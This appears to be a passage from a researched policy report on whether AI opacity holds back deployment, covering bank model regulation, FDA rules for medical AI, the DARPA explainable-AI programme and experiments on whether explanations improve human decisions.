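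### Surveys, capital models and a court case

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about what constrained their use of AI. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% were already using it. Firms named data protection most often as a regulatory constraint, and the safety and robustness of the models as the largest non-regulatory one. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and Shapley values were among the most popular. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly.

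Those last figures are evidence against the idea that financial firms refuse to deploy what they don't understand, and are consistent with a rule that firms can meet with a post hoc tool. But the survey included insurers and other firms besides lenders, and firms rated most uses as having low importance to their business. Only 2% of uses made decisions without human involvement. The survey also cannot show how many lending models a bank's validators rejected.

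European banks' capital models come closest to showing an effect. A bank has to hold capital against loans that may go bad, and EU law lets it estimate the risk with its own model only after a supervisor approves the model. The estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". In a 2021 discussion paper, the European Banking Authority cited an industry survey in which banks were using machine learning less for capital and more for credit decisions and monitoring. Banks saw the regulatory requirements as a challenge because machine learning models are harder to interpret and explain.

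Banks used machine learning to predict whether borrowers would default where they could decide for themselves, and held back where they needed permission. Because the same kind of institution was predicting the same thing in both cases, this is better evidence for "never proposed" than a bank's general complaint about regulation. The European Central Bank's guide, revised in July 2025, allows machine learning in capital models if the bank can explain the model adequately and its performance justifies the complexity.

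However, approval can also take a long time, and a bank needs it again for important changes, which discourages the use of models that developers want to retrain often. Capital models must estimate the level of risk accurately as well as rank borrowers correctly. TabPFN-3, for instance, ranked borrowers best in the 2026 benchmark but underestimated defaults. A bank that used those estimates uncorrected would hold too little capital, so a supervisor would have to reject them even if the model could be explained perfectly.

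The online bank bunq took its supervisor, the Dutch central bank, to court and largely won. The central bank had ordered bunq to change how it checked customers for money laundering. It wanted banks to ask new customers what they would use an account for, but bunq worked this out from information it already had and used software, including machine learning, to look for transactions that did not fit. In October 2022 the Netherlands' highest court for business regulation ruled that the law set a goal and left the method to the bank, and that the central bank had not shown that bunq's method fell short. The judges agreed with the central bank about some customers with political connections.

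The supervisor's main complaint was that bunq had not asked certain questions, so the case is only indirect evidence about opacity. It does show that, under a law that sets a goal, a supervisor needs evidence that an unfamiliar method fails. The capital rules instead require a bank to persuade the supervisor before it starts using one. In 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly investigating signs of money laundering in 2021 and 2022, a complaint about results.

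### The United States relaxes its rules

In March 2021, five US federal agencies asked financial firms how they managed AI and what obstacles they faced in using it, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports that some bankers worried such a request would lead to rules that held back promising credit models because they were hard to explain.

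The crackdown did not come, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both of its circulars on refusal notices among the dozens of documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and a refused applicant can still sue if those reasons are inaccurate. A lender that ignored the circulars' advice would therefore risk a court interpreting the law as the circulars did.

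The model guidance changed more. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the 2021 handbook that covered AI.

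The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for conceptual soundness but gives banks latitude in how they show it. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, a validator can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The lender with the neural network could therefore compare it with the scorecard, show that the network predicts better and investigate the customers on whom the two disagree. London, who would accept good test results in place of an explanation, would have little reason to object. Banks can also start using a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent and they control the extra risk.

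A bank that ignores the guidance will not face "supervisory criticism" for it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. These models are the hardest to explain, and they have the least specific guidance. The guidance still covers a neural network that only scores loan applicants.

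The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a recent executive order's term for what most people call AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may weigh, and the framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

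Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address AI that turns down creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every credit refusal involving AI. Regulation B already entitles consumers to the main reasons for a refusal, so the complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of supervision than as a call for a new right. An applicant can't easily tell whether the reasons in a letter are accurate, but an examiner with access to the model could check.

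Examiners still ask banks about AI. Sexton, citing Reuters, reports that by June 2026 it was coming up in every bank examination and that federal supervisors wanted banks to map its use in lending. According to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have new examination questions and risk tiers for AI. But Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, thinks banks should choose their own best uses of new technology.

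Bankers' lobbying is mixed evidence that SR 11-7 held them back. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) told the White House's science office in October 2025 that supervisors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the lack of clarity was a barrier. But it also wanted the guidance's principles to apply to banks' AI (CBA, 2025). A bank that doesn't know what its examiner will accept may well drop a project, and a clear rule requiring explanations might have held it back less than a vague one.

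It is too early to tell whether banks are now adopting machine learning for lending faster than lenders whose rules stayed the same. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) found that banks are letting AI score business borrowers, often without updating their own policies, but it does not show when they began or whether SR 26-2 influenced them. Affirm's new model is not evidence either, because Affirm is not a bank and its duty to give reasons did not change. Banks with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets, which are no longer the guidance's main audience, would be a better test.

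The agencies may gather some of the evidence themselves. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they promised to ask banks "in the near future" about model risk and their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. As of early December 2026, they did not appear to have published their request.

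## Medical AI: what the FDA asks for instead of an explanation

Banks seldom reveal why their validators rejected a model, but medical researchers have described one rejection in detail. They turned down an accurate neural network because they could not see what it had learned. This case supports Amodei's view that opacity keeps AI out of important work.

### The pneumonia network

In the mid-1990s a large US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The network was a strong candidate for a planned clinical trial,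 but the researchers chose logistic regression.

Another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, had alarmed them with a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

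Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5% in intensive care, while 11% of all patients die. The first two figures are invented, and the third is close to the death rate in one of the datasets. If nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on those records predicts a 5% risk for them, which is below average, and recommends sending them home, where 20% would die. Testing the model on records kept out of training would not expose the error, because the asthmatic patients in those records also had intensive care and died at the same 5% rate.

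The researchers were sure the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended treating them at home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but it had a single weight for asthma, which the researchers could change.

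This counts as a block. The researchers accepted that the network was more accurate, and they could have corrected its one known fault. They rejected it because they could not check it for other faults. If they had been able to read the network, they could have repaired it as they did the logistic regression. However, no regulator was involved, and the network was a candidate for a trial, not for routine care. The published account dates from about twenty years later.

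Their caution seems to have been justified. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. It calculates

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

with one term for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs of features. Each term is a graph or a heat map that a doctor can inspect. The age term, for instance, rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. The asthma term was negative again, and a doctor could set it to zero. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, probably because these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the 1990s network had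 probably made the mistake about chest pain as well, without anyone knowing.

The new model was also the most accurate of the five methods compared, with an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression. A hospital choosing in 2015 could therefore have had a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy, as Rudin would expect, but the researchers in the 1990s did not have that option.

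### When software counts as a medical device

Since December 2016, US law has made it an advantage for medical software to be reviewable. The 21st Century Cures Act took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
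2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

A company might sell software that reads a pneumonia patient's typed records and advises the doctor on admission. If the software used a neural network, the doctor would see only the advice, whereas the readable model would also show that asthma counted in favour of sending the patient home, so the doctor could reject the advice.

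The network could still meet the fourth criterion. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA asked developers to describe the algorithm's logic or methods in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation. It also wanted the software to flag missing or unusual patient data. A company can supply most of this for a neural network. But a doctor who knows that the network was trained on 9,847 patients and performed well on 4,352 others still cannot see the mistake about asthma. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendations, so a strict reader could demand the reasons for each one. European scholars disagreed in the same way about whether the GDPR requires a general description of the system or an explanation of an individual decision.

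The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm that a patient is about to have a stroke. Even if the model is perfectly clear, the doctor may not have time to review it.

Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options, rather than one specific treatment, to avoid being regulated as a device. In the January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The revision kept the fourth criterion, which Congress wrote and the agency cannot repeal.

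If a product doesn't let doctors review the basis for its advice, the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The company can still sell it, but usually needs the FDA's authorisation unless its risk is low. Reviewers assess whether the product is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and they can accept good test results without an explanation of how the model works. A company selling the pneumonia software can therefore either let doctors review the basis for its advice or show the FDA that it performs well.

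Companies that make software for reading scans do not have this choice. Under the first criterion, their software counts as a device however simple it is, so a three-rule program for reading X-rays would need the same kind of review as a neural network.

### How opaque devices reach the market

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614, 1,230 of them in radiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives the same total for the FDA's update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to the end of June. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The list is incomplete because the agency compiles it by searching public documents for AI terms.

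| Route | Devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 (96%) | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo | 40 | A new type of device with low to moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | 21 | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

For a 510(k), the company picks an existing device, called the predicate, and shows that its own has the same intended use. The technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness. For example, the predicate might find collapsed lungs on X-rays using measurements that engineers chose, while the new product uses a neural network. If tests show that the network finds collapsed lungs at least as well, the FDA can clear it even if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. Later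 products can then use the network as their predicate.

The FDA can also authorise opaque software that has no predicate. In 2018 it used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The company had tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for about 90% of the others. Its neural networks detect recognised types of damage, but clinic staff need only the result.

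The tests London had in mind were patient trials, and most of these devices have not been through one. In a *JAMA Health Forum* study of 691 devices, which IntuitionLabs summarises, only 1.6% of the public summaries cited a randomised trial, fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes, and nearly half did not state the study's design. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications and could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial.

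The FDA's reviewers know more than these figures suggest, because companies submit far more than the summaries contain. The shortage of trials is less worrying for a program that marks fractures than for one that predicts deaths, since experts can check the fractures on old X-rays. But a hospital reading a summary often has neither an explanation of the model nor enough detail to judge the tests. Companies could supply that detail without simplifying their models.

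### Why no generative model was on the list

In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that used generative AI. The agency had already cleared many neural networks, so opacity is unlikely to be the reason.

The claim that the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices depends on how the term is defined. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) found that over 100 of 1,016 authorised devices used AI to generate data, though none used a large language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface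 to a fixed protocol. That may be why the FDA does not count it as a generative AI device, since an earlier FDA summary reserves the term for devices in which generative AI is integral.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA described its difficulties with regulating generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper as citing two studies that call the technology "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current review system. Device makers often build on another company's model and have limited information about it. But the FDA's main practical problem is that reviewers normally test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and a generative model may have too many of both for that.

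Comparing two chest X-ray products helps distinguish opacity from this problem. Both use foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. DeepHealth's product marks the location of suspected abnormalities and received 510(k) clearance in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Harrison.ai's product drafts written reports. The company announced in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that the FDA had given the product this designation, which brings priority in review but not permission to sell.

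Nobody can follow either model's calculations in full, but marks on an X-ray are easier to check than a written report. A company can compare the marks with those radiologists made, whereas a report can be right or wrong in many ways and may mention a finding that isn't there. Even if the makers of the second product could explain every sentence it wrote, the FDA would still want to know how often its reports were wrong. By the attribution test, opacity is at most part of the reason.

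The agency's proposed solution is also more testing. It is considering testing generative devices on ten kinds of competence, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses, somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. None of the ten requires an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Companies would then confirm the results in clinical settings, for example by running the device alongside normal care with its answers hidden from staff. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored afterwards, although Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

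The paper does address secrecy. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model, including where the training data came from, and device makers could refer to it without seeing it. The FDA stresses on its page about the paper that none of these ideas is policy yet. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

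No authorisation appears to have followed by early December 2026, but some generative products reach patients without one. A pilot scheme exempts certain companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are choosing administrative work until the agency says what it will require. Companies have therefore probably not proposed some medical products because they don't know which tests they would have to pass.

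### Should regulators require explanations at all?

Several researchers think the FDA is right not to insist on explanations. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have detected signs of pneumonia there or something irrelevant in the same place. A doctor is likely to assume the model detected what the doctor would have looked for. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead, but accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

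Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen made a related argument in *Science* the same year. Like Rudin, they objected that a post hoc explanation may not show how the model produced its output. Two similar patients may also get quite different explanations. Rudin wants interpretable models, but Babic and his co-authors want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, using clinical trials where appropriate.

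*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues against these critics that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of a system. Julia Amann and colleagues gave a more qualified reply in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), arguing that the value of an explanation depends on how well developers have validated the system, who uses it and what they use it for.

The pneumonia network shows why validation may not be enough. Its most dangerous mistake would have improved its score in tests on old records. A trial would have revealed the mistake, but only by putting patients at risk. A post hoc method such as SHAP might have caught it earlier, because a doctor would probably have objected to seeing asthma listed as a reason for a patient's low risk.

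That danger is greatest when a model learns from patients whose treatment changed what happened to them. A program that detects tumours on X-rays is less exposed, because later treatment doesn't change what an earlier X-ray shows. Such programs can still learn other false clues, such as the word "portable" in Rudin's example, but testing them at hospitals with different equipment can reveal many of these. The case for requiring explanations is therefore stronger for software that predicts deaths or recommends treatment than for the image software that dominates the FDA's list.

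### What hospitals and doctors do

Hospitals have been willing to use models they cannot inspect. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a tool from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was a form of logistic regression whose details Epic kept secret. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its warnings with what happened to their own patients and found that it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

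Complexity has not always blocked deployment either. Duke University's hospital put Sepsis Watch, a neural network for predicting sepsis, into routine use in 2018. Its developers involved clinicians in the design, gave them a one-page summary of the model's purpose and limits, and had specialist nurses monitor the warnings and phone the doctors. They did not try to explain each prediction. *"The human body is a black box"*, their 2020 paper, describes the project.

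But doctors can ignore a tool after the hospital has bought it. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or assess children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung specialists regularly worked out why a result might have differed and took it into account. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly kept to their own judgement.

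Something similar may have happened in Copenhagen, where software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93% of cases, against 91% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The software was better at spotting cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, so they were probably disregarding some correct alerts. Amann and colleagues suggest that the lack of explanations may have contributed, though dispatchers could also have been tired of false alarms. Any count of systems in use would still include such tools as successful deployments.

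## The DARPA programme and whether explanations helped users

The radiologists and the Copenhagen dispatchers had to judge each result without knowing the reasons for it, and they probably ignored some good advice. DARPA feared that soldiers and intelligence analysts would do the same, so it paid for four years of research on AI that could explain its results to them. If explanations made people much better at using AI, armies and hospitals would have a practical reason to refuse systems that lacked explanations, whatever the law required.

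### How DARPA set up the programme

DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a software toolkit that came out of it. Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable AI systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven teams, reported a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. If the other teams received similar sums, the programme cost tens of millions of dollars.

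DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analysis, an intelligence analyst has to reject the software's false alarms and notice when its patterns are out of date. In autonomy, an operator has to decide when to use a drone or robot, including on missions its designers never planned for. The teams mostly worked on stand-ins for these jobs. Gunning and Aha list answering questions about photographs, recognising activities in video, flying a simulated drone and playing the strategy game StarCraft II.

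DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain, so it funded three approaches for developers to choose from. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features people could name. Others built models that were readable from the start, as Rudin recommends. Still others fitted a simpler model to the behaviour of a finished black box, as LIME does.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as someone who knew the subject but not machine learning. DARPA tested whether explanations helped people use the systems, and hoped they would also let people find and correct a system's mistakes. It treated this as a bonus because correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning methods at the time.

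### A game player with nothing to explain

The Charles River team began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn points. The network played about as well as a person and sometimes turned onto a side path just before an enemy reached it.

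The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, such as that the player turned west because of an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. But when they removed the enemy and ran the network again, its moves followed no sensible pattern. They spent a long time looking for a fault in their explanation software before they suspected the network. Then they tried the game with fewer enemies, with parts of the board already covered and with the player in a different place. The score fell sharply every time. The network had memorised good moves for familiar situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) calls its actions "fundamentally unexplainable".

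The search for an explanation had exposed a defect that ordinary testing missed, much as readable rules exposed the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma. However, confirming the defect required only tests on a wider range of boards, not an explanation. London could fairly reply that the first tests had been too narrow. Training on a wider range also helped. In another game, the type of algorithm used for Amidar handled about 80% of new levels after training on 10,000 variants, and a different algorithm handled 90%.

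The team's first study with StarCraft II also went badly, this time because the AI needed so many tactics to play well that nobody could learn its habits in the hour available. For the final study, the researchers used a small custom version in which participants defended a base and could hand one of their two groups of marines to the AI. They rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of marines.

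After seeing explanations, participants were better at choosing when to use the AI, and their scores improved. Some used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would not fail. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. This is a success for DARPA's premise, but the AI's worst faults were short rules that the researchers had written. Such rules can be explained in a sentence, while the faults of an ordinary neural network may have no such short description.

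Druce and colleagues thought their most important lesson was how hard it is to correct a user's wrong idea of an AI. Some participants saw a few failures and wanted nothing more to do with the AI. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it on the grounds that no human player would fail that way. One said the AI was "scared of the big enemies". To correct these ideas, Druce and colleagues had to give a tutorial and ask participants to read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The researchers suggest that a simpler, less capable AI may sometimes make a better partner than a complex one, which would be a reason to redesign a system even if no rule required it.

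### Four kinds of explanation and no winner

Researchers at Oregon State University, another of DARPA's teams, compared explanations of an AI that controlled a tank in a simple game and had to choose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants tried to predict 14 of its decisions, then wrote down how they thought it worked. One group saw no explanations. A second saw heat maps of what had influenced the AI, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both.

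Only the group that saw both wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. In every group, success at predicting what the AI would do varied greatly from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving over time. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues concluded in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no single explanation suited all the people and situations.

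The researchers suspected that people could not make sense of an AI that had no coherent model of the game. Their next AI looked ahead through possible moves, which they could display as a branching tree. In a study with 22 students, those who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 from those who saw an AI that did not look ahead. The groups were small, and the number of comments does not measure the quality of decisions.

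The largest improvement came from changing what people did with the explanations. Since the 1970s, US Army units have held after-action reviews, in which they compare what should have happened with what did. The Oregon State researchers adapted this for AI. Participants wrote down what they thought the AI should do, watched what it did and then used the explanation to work out why. In a final experiment, everyone had the same explanations but only some followed the review process. Those who followed it filed an average of 13.2 reports of faulty reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten known faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

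A regulator would not secure this benefit by requiring an explanation with every output. The users who found the faults had a procedure and time to follow it, but an analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear might have neither.

People may also be able to learn to predict a system by watching it. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a study, partly funded by DARPA, in which 280 online workers tried to predict a neural network's answers to questions about photographs. Workers with no practice guessed the exact answer 21% of the time. Those who had first practised on 50 examples, seeing the network's actual answer after each guess, reached 51%. They had learned, for instance, that the network usually answered "no" when asked if it was raining. Heat maps and charts of the network's confidence made no significant difference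 to either group. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

### Why a persuasive explanation can make decisions worse

Other researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87%. Researchers cannot tell from such an experiment whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, because people who just agree with a more accurate AI will also improve.

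Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, using LIME, they reached 88%, not a significant change. Explanations chosen by a human expert did no better.

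The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people shown reasons for the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Researchers call the second effect over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that explanations make people accept correct advice slightly more often but reject wrong advice much less often:

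| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Accuracy if the AI is right 84% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95% | 60% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| With explanations | 97% | 45% | 88.7% | 94.4% |

With the less accurate AI, people lose more accuracy by accepting its mistakes than they gain by accepting its correct answers. The reverse is true with the more accurate AI, and the two effects balance when the AI is right about 88% of the time. Even when average accuracy rises, the overall result can be worse if the mistakes people now miss are the serious ones, such as an undetected cancer.

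Explanations can support wrong answers because wrong answers usually have some evidence in their favor. A beer review may praise the smell and then complain about the taste. If the AI wrongly calls the review positive, it highlights the praise, and a hurried reader may never get to the complaint. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

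Some people do not seem to examine explanations at all. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with help from a neural network. Its predictions made their guesses more accurate. Adding pictures meant to show which parts of the face mattered to the prediction did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the network, even when the pictures were random.

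### Readable models and their mistakes

Rudin, who distrusts post hoc explanations, might expect better results from a model that people can read directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions, which used either two or eight pieces of information.

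People who saw the two-part formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its advice on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better to follow it. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's price was much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Anyone who read the formula could have seen this, but surprisingly, people who saw it stayed closer to the bad price than people who did not.

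The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the strange layout. In another experiment, they pointed out to some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the price better when they had estimated it themselves before learning about the model. Oregon State's review similarly had people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's.

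This result weakens Rudin's argument that people can spot errors in a readable model, at least for people who see one prediction after another. Her examples mostly involve analysts who study a model for weeks before anyone uses it. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule this way. A readable model may therefore be more useful to the people who approve a system than to those who use it every day.

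### Experiments with doctors and factory workers

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when its predictions came with heat maps of the patient's X-ray.

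The researchers also built biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with pneumonia, which gave any clinician who examined them a good reason to ignore the model. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

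The heat maps did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, but they were a poor safeguard against a bad model. This matters for the FDA's exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review, because a doctor who can review the basis may still miss what is wrong with it. Better training might help, but the experiment did not test that.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

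Explanations did clearly help in two experiments that Julian Senoner and colleagues published the same year, in which factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Heat maps improved the workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7, compared with the same AI without them. In both tasks, the expert could look at the highlighted spot and see whether anything was wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, had argued in 2023 that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to verify. That fits both results, since a highlighted scratch is easy to check but a highlighted patch of lung does not tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure.

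DARPA was therefore right that people often misjudge AI, but too confident that explanations would correct this. If a hospital refused an accurate system only because users would get no explanations, it could not assume that explanations would have improved the users' decisions. It would have a better case for refusing if the explanations were for the people testing the system.

### What the US military required

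The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while DARPA's programme was still running. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, and that the methods, data sources and documentation must be auditable.

A neural network can meet much of this standard. For one that marks vehicles in drone footage, the department can record which images trained it, how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, and what its operators learned about its limits. These records don't explain why the network marked a particular truck. Like the FDA, the department can accept documentation and test results where a strict reader of the standard might have wanted an explanation.

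The rules for weapons are more demanding. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most of these before development and again before use. Designers must let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and operators must be able to understand the controls and see the weapon's status. The revised directive also calls for technology and data that relevant staff can explain. An official could cite that requirement to refuse an opaque weapon, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

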